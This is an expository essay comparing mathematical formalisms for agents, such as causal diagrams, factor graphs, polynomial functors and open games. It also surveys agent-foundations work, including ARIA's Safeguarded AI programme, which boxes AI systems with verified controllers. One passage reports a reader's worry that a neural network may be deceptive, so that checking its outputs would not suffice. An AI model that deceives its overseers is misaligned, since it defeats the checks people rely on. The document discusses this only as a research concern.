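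*Bayesian Networks, Markov Networks, Moralisation, Triangulation* (Lorenzin and Zanasi, 2025) studies moralisation, a closely related translation from Bayesian networks to Markov networks. A Bayesian network is an arrow diagram that gives each variable's probabilities in terms of its parents, while a Markov network has edges without arrowheads. Moralisation drops the arrowheads and adds an edge between any two parents of the same variable. It never introduces an independence that the original lacked, but it can hide one that the original had, as it does for the heater and the cooler.

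Moralisation needs only the graph, whereas triangulation, the usual way back, also needs calculations with the probabilities. Triangulation does not restore what moralisation lost. The moralised graph of the two machines is a triangle, so the new arrow diagram has an arrow between the heater and the cooler that the original did not have. The direction of this arrow depends on the order in which the modeller lists the variables.

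Translation preserves interventions less well, because an undirected graph has only one operation for both observing a variable and intervening on it. Suppose a visitor with a stove makes the room warm whatever the machines are doing. This is no evidence about the heater, so the probability that it is on should stay at 0.5. In the undirected graph, the only option is to clamp *N* to "warm", as if the warmth had merely been observed, and that gives 0.86. Schmidt (2009), in *Some Notes on Generalized Interventional Potentials*, points out that observing and intervening are equivalent under most interpretations of undirected graphs. Lorenzin and Zanasi's version of the arrow language omits a component that earlier work used for interventions, because the translation would not respect composition if they kept it.

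### Putting the arrows back

*Extending Factor Graphs so as to Unify Directed and Undirected Graphical Models* (Frey, 2012) repairs part of the loss by allowing arrowheads in factor graphs. An arrow from a variable to a factor marks the variable as a parent, and an arrow from a factor to a variable marks it as a child. To convert a Bayesian network, the modeller joins the arrows that enter each variable at a new factor. Removing these factors and reconnecting the arrows gives back exactly the original network.

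Frey also gives a rule for reading independences from the graph. Two variables are independent given the observed variables if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains an observed variable, or if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable or factor and neither that node nor anything downstream of it has been observed. The arrows from the heater and the cooler meet at the room's factor, so the path between the two devices is blocked until the temperature is observed.

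Directed factor graphs can express some combinations of independences that neither Bayesian networks nor Markov networks can. Suppose a display shows the temperature of either the bedroom or the hall, depending on a selector, and the two temperatures are independent. Someone who knows the selector's position and reads the display learns about only one room, so the temperatures remain independent. A Bayesian network has arrows from both rooms to the display, so it does not show that they remain independent after the reading. A Markov network shows that they are independent once the selector and the display are known, but not that they were independent beforehand. Frey splits the display's rule into two factors, one for each room, and each factor equals 1 when the selector points to the other room. The resulting graph shows all the independences. Converting it to a Bayesian network would lose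 some of them, so translation in this direction can lose information too.

Frey's arrows mark conditional probabilities and do not have to run from cause to effect. A modeller who wants interventions still has to stipulate that they do, or add something to the graph. Winn (2012), in *Causality with Gates*, adds gates, which switch parts of a graph on and off. A gate around the thermostat's rule could switch it off whenever somebody holds the heater on, so that ordinary message passing no longer infers a cold room from the heater being on. Winn shows that reading independences from gated graphs covers everything in Pearl's calculus of interventions. This works because the graph now has a variable for whether anyone intervened.

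### From learners to polynomials

Some translations lose nothing from the original model. *Learners' Languages* (Spivak, 2021) translates simple lenses into maps between polynomials. A simple lens from a set *A* to a set *B* has a forward function *A* → *B* and a backward function *A* × *B* → *A*. The translation sends the set *A* to the polynomial *Ay*ᴬ, which has one output for each element of *A* and accepts any element of *A* as input. For example, {cold, warm} becomes 2*y*². The maps from *Ay*ᴬ to *By*ᴮ are exactly the simple lenses from *A* to *B*. If both sets have two elements, there are 4 forward functions and 16 backward functions, so there are 64 lenses, which equals the number of maps from 2*y*² to itself.

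The same move covers systems that learn. Suppose a learner predicts from the temperature in the street whether a room will be warm. It has a set of possible parameters *P* and three functions:

- implement, *A* × *P* → *B*, makes a prediction from an input;
- update, *A* × *B* × *P* → *P*, changes the parameters when the right answer arrives;
- request, *A* × *B* × *P* → *A*, returns an input that serves as the right answer for an earlier learner.

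The request allows learners to compose. If another learner supplies the street temperature by interpreting a weather forecast, it uses the room learner's request as its target.

Spivak proves that learners from *A* to *B* are the same as coalgebras on a single polynomial, with the learner's parameters as the coalgebra's state. When both sets have two elements, the polynomial is 64*y*⁴. Each of the 64 outputs is an entire lens, which is a current way of making predictions and passing back corrections. Each of the four inputs is a training example, which pairs a street temperature with a room temperature.

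The larger setting allows systems that simple lenses exclude. A system's inputs can differ from its outputs, and one system can contain several others. The wiring between them can also depend on a state that changes with experience. Spivak compares this state to an officer who rearranges how employees pass information after seeing how the world responds. The setting also has a logic for stating requirements that must continue to hold whatever inputs arrive, such as "this learner follows gradient descent".

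A coalgebra with states *S* and interface *p* contains the same information as a map *Sy*ˢ → *p*. Even so, Spivak warns against comparing two coalgebras by looking for a map between their polynomials *Sy*ˢ that fits with both interfaces. A step-preserving map between coalgebras only runs forward, from states to states, while a map of polynomials also has a backward part.

A translation can preserve each model but change which models count as the same. For example, one heater might switch between on and off at every clock tick, while another never switches. No step-preserving map relates them, and anyone can see the difference after one tick. Yet the polynomial comparison would count them as the same, because its backward part can swap "on" and "off" when it returns the next state.

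Translating an open game into a map of polynomials also loses the players' goals. The map keeps the lens formed by the game's play and coplay but omits the best-response relation, so a player who wants warmth and a player who wants cold can have the same map.

### From game trees to open games

Translating a model into a causal graph can also lose the agents' goals. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) draws related examples as a causal graph, an influence diagram and an influence diagram with several agents. Only the last diagram models the adversary as making strategic choices. Converting it to the ordinary influence diagram loses the adversary's strategy, and converting that to a causal graph loses everyone's aims as well. Kenton and colleagues' conversion between game graphs and mechanised graphs keeps the aims, but only under strong assumptions.

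Game trees already contain goals, and the difficulty is finding a place for them in an open game. A game tree branches at each move, and each branching point is labelled with the player who moves there. Points that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. The ends of the branches list every player's payoffs. Capucci and colleagues translate such trees into open games with agency.

Suppose Ida sets the heater and Joe then sets the cooler without seeing what she did. In the tree, Joe has two branching points, one for each of Ida's moves. The translation first treats him as if he could see the heater, so he has four strategies, such as "cool only if the heater is on". It then copies a single choice to both points, which leaves him with two strategies, "cool" and "don't cool". Finally, it groups each player's decisions and gives each player a rule for selecting among strategies.

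Capucci and colleagues prove that the resulting open game has the same Nash equilibria as the tree. They leave other solution concepts to later work, including subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be rational even at points that play never reaches. Suppose Joe can see whether the heater is on and threatens to run the cooler all night if Ida turns the heater on, even though he would rather put up with the warmth. If Ida believes him and leaves the heater off, this can be a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect because Joe would not want to carry out the threat.

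A game tree must put simultaneous moves in some order and hide the earlier move from the later player. An open game can place the two decisions side by side, but the translation keeps the tree's order. A modeller must know that this order was only a drawing convention before replacing it. Many open games do not come from any tree under this translation, because trees make almost no use of coplay.

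### Diagrams made of boxes and wires

Several of these languages can also use string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) treats a Bayesian network as a functor from such diagrams to tables of probabilities. The diagram specifies which variables feed into which boxes, and the functor assigns each box its table. For the thermostat, one box produces the present temperature, another turns it into a setting, and a third turns the setting into the next temperature. If a variable is both an input to a box and one of the results, its wire splits into copies.

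Jacobs and colleagues model an intervention as surgery on this diagram. They remove the box that produces a variable, discard its inputs, and replace it with a source that makes every value equally likely. In the thermostat example, a coin flip would then set the heater, and the room would be warm at the next step with probability 0.55. The surgery is defined on the diagram before probabilities are assigned, so it works for every network with that shape.

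Their main example uses invented figures on smoking. In the data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer, but a hidden factor might make people both smoke and fall ill. Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the hidden factor does not affect tar directly. The diagram then splits into two parts that the data can determine separately. One part shows that 59% of smokers have tar. The other shows that the chance of cancer would be 76% with tar and 23% without it if someone could set the tar directly. If everyone had to smoke, the chance of cancer would therefore be

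0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23 ≈ 0.54.

If nobody smoked, it would be 25%. Smoking still about doubles the risk, but the raw figures exaggerated its effect.

In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) show that a certain class of string diagrams corresponds one to one with causal diagrams without cycles. They allow any replacement for a box, such as a heater held on or a rewired thermostat. Their open causal models have inputs and compose in sequence and side by side.

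A diagram can contain arrows that the equations don't use. Suppose a modeller draws an arrow from the present temperature to the next one, although the equation for the next temperature doesn't depend on the present one. Holding the heater on removes the arrows into the heater variable *H* but leaves the unused arrow in place. A diagram derived from the equations would not have that arrow. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which surgery, the removal of arrows into a variable that is held fixed, has the same result on both graphs.

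### Is this common ground?

Several formalisms use similar diagrams. *String diagrams for game theory* (Hedges, 2015) draws games as boxes that can be joined in two ways, by sequential play or by simultaneous play. Lorenzin and Zanasi observe that string diagrams closely resemble factor graphs. Polynomial functors also have wiring diagrams, and Niu and Spivak report that at least 12 of the 59 talks at a 2022 conference on applied category theory referred to these functors or their close relatives.

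Formalisms that use similar diagrams can have different rules for wires. In a causal string diagram, a wire carries a variable forward, and the modeller can copy or discard it. In the language for Markov networks, any wire can bend, so an input can become an output and the direction of influence is lost. In an open game, some wires carry payoffs backward, and the modeller cannot freely turn them around. Two researchers using different formalisms can therefore draw the same diagram but disagree about which changes to it are allowed.

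Surgery is also not part of the basic language of string diagrams. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) points out that earlier accounts define an intervention as an operation on whole diagrams, not as a box or wire within them. The paper represents some interventions within the diagram by adding a label for whether to cut a wire or leave it alone, much as Winn's gates do for factor graphs. String diagrams preserve composition best. They can preserve interventions if the modeller adds surgery or labels, but representing goals still requires something like a best-response relation. Lorenz and Tull note that the modeller must also still choose the variables when redrawing a causal model as a string diagram.

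### The five formalisms compared

| | Causal diagrams | Factor graphs | Coalgebras | Polynomial functors | Open games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Variables that someone could set separately | Variables, and a function that splits into factors | States and a type of behaviour | Outputs, and the inputs each one allows | Observations, moves, payoffs and a standard for good responses |
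| Where state lives | In variables that carry influence to the next step | In variables that link one step to the next | In the set of states | In a set of states added to the interface | In a set of states added for repeated play |
| Interface | Arrows into and out of decisions, or open root variables | Half-edges | Inputs and outputs set by the type | The polynomial | Two sets running forward and two running back |
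| Composition | One model supplies another's root variables | Join half-edges and multiply | Feed outputs into inputs | Wire interfaces together | In sequence or side by side |
| Two models are the same if | Their equations and noise match | Their products match | They are bisimilar | Their interfaces match and they are bisimilar | Their strategies match in play, coplay and best responses |
| Where choice enters | In decision variables | In the modeller's list of controlled variables | In an observer's interpretation | Outside the language | In best responses or selection functions |
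| The thermostat | Not an agent once built, but a decision if its designers could respond | A table of the same kind as the room's | A two-state machine that an observer can interpret as an agent | A system with the same interface as the room, 2*y*² | A poor maximiser of warmth, or a function with no choice |

### Notational variants or rivals?

A modeller can translate between some pairs of languages and back without losing anything, such as between acyclic causal diagrams and Lorenz and Tull's string diagrams, or between Bayesian networks and the directed factor graphs that Frey makes from them. If the five formalisms were notational variants, this would be true of any two of them.

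Translating a causal diagram into a plain factor graph loses the direction of causation. Suppose a fair coin sets the heater (*H*), and the room (*N*) is warm with probability 0.9 when the heater is on and 0.2 when it is off. The diagrams *H* → *N* and *N* → *H* can both reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, and both become the same function in a factor graph. But if somebody holds the heater on, the room is warm with probability 0.9 in the first diagram and 0.55 in the second. No method of translating back can recover the original diagram from the factor graph.

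A defender of the claim can reply that adding arrows or gates to the plain factor graph language makes it equivalent. This is true, but only because the modeller then has to supply the direction of the arrows, which the plain factor graph does not contain.

The formalisms differ on whether the thermostat in the last row of the table is an agent, but this does not make them rivals, because each verdict answers a different question. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the device's rule would change if its effects changed. Biehl and Virgo ask whether some combination of beliefs and rewards would make the rule the best one. An open game tests whether the rule is a good response by a standard that the modeller supplies. The three answers are consistent with one another and with the room being warm on 53% of steps.

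The formalisms do conflict when people treat one of these questions as the definition of an agent, or keep only one model of a system. For example, an engineer who merges the counting thermostat's bisimilar states and discards the original model no longer has a model in which an alarm can be connected to the count.

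## Have disagreements over formalism stalled or advanced agent foundations?

Suppose two researchers describe the same thermostat in different formalisms and reach different conclusions about it. Their disagreement advances agent foundations if someone compares the two descriptions, finds the assumption on which they differ, and proves something that other people go on to use. It stalls the field if each side keeps working in its own formalism and nobody makes the comparison.

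The dispute over actor-critic systems advanced the field, since Christiano's 2019 objection received a diagnosis in 2022 and a supporting proof in 2026. Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with causal diagrams also led to progress, in the form of factored sets and their theorem about independence. The argument over Markov blankets had mixed results. It led to proofs that two definitions differ, but also to replies that protected the theory by narrowing its scope.

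Only a handful of people took part in each of these exchanges. Two larger efforts tried to bring whole communities together.

### The 2021 summit

In May 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, held an online summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions", with six three-hour sessions over three weeks. Spivak, Garrabrant and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch organised it. Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the official recorder, explains in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that safety researchers rely on ideas such as agency and control that nobody has put into good mathematical form. The hope was that category theorists could help, because they specialise in structures that numbers describe poorly.

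Many of the speakers came with a language of their own:

| Speaker | Language | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Finite factored sets | Inferring causes without a given list of variables |
| John Wentworth | Graphical models of probability | Defining an abstraction as the information that matters far away |
| Stuart Armstrong | Generalised models and Cartesian frames | Working with models that leave much undefined |
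| Toby St. Clere Smithe | Polynomial functors and related categories | Describing points of view and actions |
| Sophie Libkind | Machines and resource sharers | Joining systems by wires or by shared variables |
| John Baez | Symmetric monoidal categories | Describing systems that keep exchanging inputs and outputs |
| David Jaz Myers | Sheaves | Handling models that disagree |

In a talk, Myers described three attitudes to models of the world. On the first, there is one model, and whatever it contains is real. On the second, there are many equivalent models, and what is real is whatever stays the same when we move between them. On the third, the models are not equivalent, and the way to handle their disagreements is part of the model. The five formalisms for agents require the third attitude, because translating between them can lose interventions or goals.

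Libkind conjectured that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things mostly through inputs and outputs, and only a little by sharing variables with them. By this definition, the thermostat and the room would be clearly separate, while two people carrying a table would be less clearly separate.

Between the talks, Hirsh noticed that a safety researcher would pose a problem and somebody, often a category theorist, would question its main concept. When one safety researcher wanted to control AI, someone asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. When another wanted to build truthful AI, someone replied that no models are true. The safety researcher answered that they could make sense of what they meant by truth in the cases they cared about.

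Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why this was frustrating. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt to move from questioning a concept to supplying tools for the problem. This is one observer's impression, and he condensed the exchanges when he wrote them down, but it carries some weight because he was criticising his own side.

The answer to the thermostat question is that the thermostat and the room affect each other, since holding the heater on changes the temperature and holding the room cold changes the heater's setting. Showing that one of them is in control in some further sense requires another test. Kenton and colleagues published such a test the following year, which checks whether a system's rule would change if its effects on the world did. The finished thermostat and the room both fail this test, which suggests looking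 for control in whoever designed the thermostat. This second half of the argument would have been useful to a safety researcher in 2021, when only the first half was available.

Hirsh thought that safety researchers could learn from how mathematicians handle paradoxes. Russell's paradox arises if every description defines a set, because the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would then contain itself exactly if it did not. One traditional solution is to list the permitted ways of making new sets from old ones. Safety researchers might likewise specify the structure that "control" or "truth" needs in each setting, instead of assuming that it makes sense everywhere. Hirsh counted factored sets as a success of this kind, because Garrabrant had stopped taking the variables for granted and made the division into variables part of the mathematics.

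He also proposed a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", where people from both fields would do the work that a stalled disagreement lacks, by applying some of the abstractions together and finding out whether any were good for the job.

Some of the people involved later worked on a much larger project. David Dalrymple, who had recorded a conversation about AI safety and category theory for participants to watch before the summit, designed a British government programme that employs many category theorists. Myers leads one of its teams. The summit did not necessarily lead to the programme, since they already shared interests.

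### Safeguarded AI

The programme is called Safeguarded AI, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has given it £59 million. In Dalrymple's original plan, people would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify what must not happen in it. An AI system would then design a controller and prove that the controller meets the specification. A simpler program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

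This plan needs a language for the models. ARIA's call for theorists, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists open games, structural causal models, factor graphs and many other kinds of model that a single language should ideally cover. It describes the division of mathematical modelling into groups unfamiliar with each other's abstractions as "part of the problem to be solved". ARIA offered theorists up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to spend another £1.9 million on the second, together about 9% of the programme's budget.

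Some of ARIA's requirements would turn disagreements between formalisms into statements that a computer can check. The language should let users state that two models are bisimilar, that one is a sound simplification of the other, or that their behaviour differs by no more than a given amount. Nobody would then have to choose one standard of sameness for every purpose. The counting thermostat and the plain one are bisimilar. A perfect thermostat and one that errs once in a million readings are not, but the difference in their behaviour could be within the given amount.

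ARIA also wanted models that combine probability with plain ignorance. With such a model, the two engineers who tested the heater and the cooler separately could give a range for the chance of a warm room with both machines on, such as 0.5 to 0.8, instead of guessing a single value. Any guarantee would then have to hold for every value in the range. This is harder to achieve than a guarantee for one value, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary rule for combining the two effects. The engineers still have to choose a range that contains the true value of 0.6.

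ARIA settled one question through its funding, as it was unlikely to support approaches that clash with probabilistic or causal modelling. This can end a disagreement among the people a funder pays, but it doesn't show which side was right.

The teams had reasons to cooperate. ARIA expected them to meet every quarter and look for ways to make their abstractions more compatible. It also planned to survey them confidentially twice a year about whether they were using one another's results.

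In August 2025, 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, found it remarkable how many of the UK's applied category theorists had joined. The Topos Institute had opened a British branch, largely with ARIA's money, and was demonstrating CatColab, its software for building models. Baez had decided to stay out, partly because the programme could have bad effects as well as good ones. But his work on joining open systems together, which a team was using to model epidemics, had helped inspire Libkind and Myers's theory of systems, which now looked likely to be important to the programme.

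Capucci, who did join, replied to Baez that the project amounted to "next-gen control theory". By Capucci's account, the category theorists are mostly assembling existing tools, such as rules for composing systems, methods for checking models and languages for probability. The main novelty is doing all of it at once. This is an ambitious answer to the fragmentation ARIA complained about, but it seems likely to add little new theory about agents.

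The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay teams to develop AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools, but now thought that many of these abilities would soon arrive without his help. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to the tools. Nora Ammann later took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the theorists' contracts and objectives stayed the same, while the applications shifted from physical systems such as energy grids towards cybersecurity.

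*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, still aims for one foundation in which people can express and combine more specialised modelling languages. Ammann bets that category theory can provide it, because electronic circuits, Petri nets and string diagrams all consist of objects related by specific rules. The foundation must also support specifications such as a limit on how much more likely harm becomes than if the system had done nothing. A plain factor graph would not be enough, because it doesn't distinguish between observing that a system does nothing and making it do nothing.

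The programme will run until the end of 2027. In autumn 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed Myers's project on systems theory, Capucci's on specification languages and Filippo Bonchi's on coalgebraic metrics as active. It listed Fabio Zanasi's project on string diagrams for probability and Vanessa Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety as closed, which may only mean that their grants had ended.

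In April 2026, Capucci and Myers, who belong to two of the separately funded teams, published a joint paper on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system so that the number never rises as the system runs, and engineers use it to prove that the system is stable. Capucci and Myers study how to get such a proof for a whole system from facts about its parts. ARIA had hoped for this kind of cooperation. However, the main product of the theory work, a single definition of the common languages about as long as a dissertation, was still an aim in May 2026.

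The Safeguarded AI programme could succeed without clarifying what an agent is. One reader objected to Baez that checking a neural network's outputs isn't enough, because the network may be deceptive, and that safety would need a theory of what happens inside it. Baez answered that Dalrymple is deliberately agnostic about how a powerful AI will work and is designing only the box around it. A proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable is equally good whether or not the controller has goals. The programme shows that these formalisms can attract money and collaborators, but it tests them as languages for engineering, and most of the disputes about agency fall outside its scope.

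### A language for connecting AI agents

William Waites, a computer scientist, has applied category theory to agents that already exist. Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, presents a programming language called plumbing, which connects agents built on large language models. Each wire carries a stream of messages of a fixed type, such as text or whole numbers. The boxes are agents and a few standard operations:

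- copy sends the same messages down two wires;
- discard throws messages away;
- merge combines two streams into one, because a language model can read only one;
- barrier waits for a message from each of two streams and passes them on as a pair;
- map applies a function to every message;
- filter removes messages that fail a condition.

Boxes can go in sequence or side by side, and a finished diagram can serve as a single box in a larger one. Before anything runs, a compiler checks that each output's type matches that of the input it connects to. If someone wrote the thermostat and the room in this language, the compiler would accept a wire that carried the thermostat's setting to the room, but reject one that carried the room's temperature to an input meant for settings. It would also accept Levine's miswired thermostat, because reversing a setting doesn't change its type.

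In one of Waites's examples, three agents produce a cover letter for a job application. The first writes a draft from the applicant's documents, the second checks its accuracy, and the third scores how compelling it is. Inaccurate drafts and drafts that score below 85 go back to the first agent with comments. Waites points out that the types and the wiring, rather than an instruction in a prompt, prevent the third agent from seeing the documents.

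The types guarantee less than this suggests. In Waites's program, the second agent passes its own commentary to the third along with the draft. The commentary can be any text, so it could quote the documents. Passing on only the draft would prevent this, but the compiler accepts both versions.

In another example, two agents argue for and against a proposition. A barrier pairs their arguments, and a judge either gives a verdict or orders another round. The judge can also lower the debaters' temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words, to make the debate more focused. The compiler can guarantee that the judge receives one argument from each side, but Waites says that whether the debate converges is still a research question.

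An agent has a state because it remembers the conversation so far. Waites argues that modelling this state with lenses would be formally correct but "the wrong level of abstraction for engineering". The language instead treats an agent as a sealed box and specifies which messages can change its settings. A second post by Baez and Waites (2026), nine days later, covered more complex uses of this approach.

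This choice makes sense without a refutation of lenses. An engineer who wants to catch a bad connection before paying for a failed run doesn't need a theory of the agent's memory, but a researcher who asks what an agent believes probably does. Waites has released a working compiler that others can use. But the case for it rests on examples and the general benefits of type checking, without a measured comparison against existing tools. Like Safeguarded AI, the language also doesn't specify what the agents in its boxes want.

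### Is agent foundations mathematics or science?

If formalisms can be useful without explaining agency, we need some other way to tell whether they explain it. In August 2025, Altair's essay *Agent foundations* started a long argument about this. Altair thinks agent foundations differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. It is about a real phenomenon, whereas mathematicians can study axioms that correspond to nothing real. Scientists test their theories on what they observe, but the powerful agents that worry Altair don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment.

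People often ask researchers in agent foundations what experiments they plan to do, which Altair compares to asking why they haven't soldered a prototype. Chemists needed a great deal of data because everyday observation is consistent with many theories of matter. With agents, Altair argues, we already have plenty of experience and know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, but we don't yet understand what follows from what we know.

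Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair suggested that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but admitted to not being very confident about this. Some readers doubted it, since Turing's paper answered a question in pure mathematics and the practical work came later. The main comparison still holds, because the theory came before the machines, but the correction weakens the idea that people can produce such a theory on demand.

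In the 1930s, logicians had several definitions of computation, including Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus. They proved that these definitions cover the same functions, which became one of the best reasons to think that computation is a single, natural idea. Formalisms for agents have not converged in this way. A finished thermostat is an agent by Biehl and Virgo's definition but not by the test that Kenton and colleagues use. There may be no single idea of agency to converge on, or researchers may not have found the right definitions yet.

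The longest reply to Altair's *Agent foundations* was hostile. The critic argued that stories about elegant theories that turned out to be true are a biased sample, because nobody retells the many elegant theories that described nothing. Humans and current AI systems are both somewhat agentic and can be studied now, so the critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about more powerful systems if it explained nothing about either. The critic also thought that one of the most important questions was empirical, namely in what ways humans and AI models behave like agents at all.

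Another reader defended armchair theorizing with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity. The reader added that most experiments also fail to produce anything useful, so a high failure rate doesn't discredit a method. The critic replied that those theories succeeded because scientists later tested them and corrected or discarded the ones that failed.

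Altair then narrowed the claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like running machine-learning code, not all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries whether assumptions match the world, and intends to apply a theory once there is one. After a little over three years of work, there was still no theory to check, and Altair would not be surprised if producing one took a few more. When another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test, Altair replied that the goal was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

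This is a more reasonable position, but it doesn't fit easily with the essay's claim that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon. If a finished theory will make predictions about existing models, those models can already help rule out bad candidate theories. One reader gave an example of a tested prediction involving Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. The reader had expected language models to approximate it reasonably well from examples in their prompt, without extra training, and reported that they did, but called the evidence very loose.

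Besides proving theorems and running experiments on language models, researchers can work through one small example in two formalisms and see where the answers differ. Jørgensen and colleagues did this when they compared a detailed causal model with a coarse one, and Hirsh's second summit would have done it for more formalisms at once. The exercise takes little work and can expose a bad definition long before a theory is ready to test experimentally.

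In a separate response, one reader saw the whole purpose of agent foundations as producing a paradigm, meaning an agreed set of concepts and methods, and proposed replacing agents with "outcome influencing systems" as the basic concept. The proposal may turn out to be better, but it is only another vocabulary until someone shows that it gives different or clearer answers about a particular system.

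Another reader rejected the search for a single theory. The study of thinking already includes Turing on computation, Noam Chomsky on syntax and Charles Darwin on evolution, and on this view it will keep growing new branches without ever reaching a final theory. If that is right, having five formalisms is no more a failure than having both syntax and logic. Another commenter raised a third possibility, that agents resemble the complex systems biologists study. Biologists first observed that animals' metabolic rates follow a regular pattern as body size increases, and researchers later derived the pattern from the way bodies distribute resources. If the study of agents is similar, observation would have to guide the choice of mathematics.

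### Why has progress been slow?

Disagreement over formalism is only one possible reason for slow progress; another is that the field has few researchers. Altair hopes it could one day have as many as cosmology or nuclear physics, but it now has far fewer. The actor-critic dispute fits this explanation, because a small model is enough to illustrate the mathematics, yet seven years passed between Christiano's objection and the proof that partly answered it. But more researchers would not be enough on their own, since the free energy principle has a much larger literature and its supporters and critics still disagree about what a Markov blanket is.

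The Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped organise the 2021 summit and produced Garrabrant's work on factored sets, but in 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Losing a main sponsor could slow any small field, but a change in 2024 can't explain why so many of the basic questions were still open in 2021.

A third explanation is that trained models drew researchers away. Experiments on them give quick results, and Altair agrees that they are useful in other parts of AI safety. Anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years also has less reason to begin a mathematical project that might take ten. But ARIA responded to rapid progress in trained models by moving £18 million towards mathematical tools for verifying software and other systems. That helped the formalisms more than the study of agency.

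The problems themselves are also hard, which, unlike the other explanations, accounts for why different formalisms fail at the same point. In Newcomb's problem, causal diagrams, factor graphs and open games all leave the modeller to decide what else would change if the agent chose differently. Researchers who had agreed in 2021 to use only one of these languages would still have had to make that decision, so the choice of language is probably not the main obstacle there.

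Disagreement over formalism does more harm when a problem is easier and the results already exist in another formalism. The two engineers could waste months if one used resource sharers, the other used polynomials, and neither noticed that they were making different assumptions about the room. Nobody can measure how often this has happened in agent foundations, because researchers rarely report which comparisons they didn't make, and there is no similar field that settled on one formalism early to compare against. Counting shared results would give a partial answer. ARIA surveys its teams on whether they use each other's work, but the replies are confidential.
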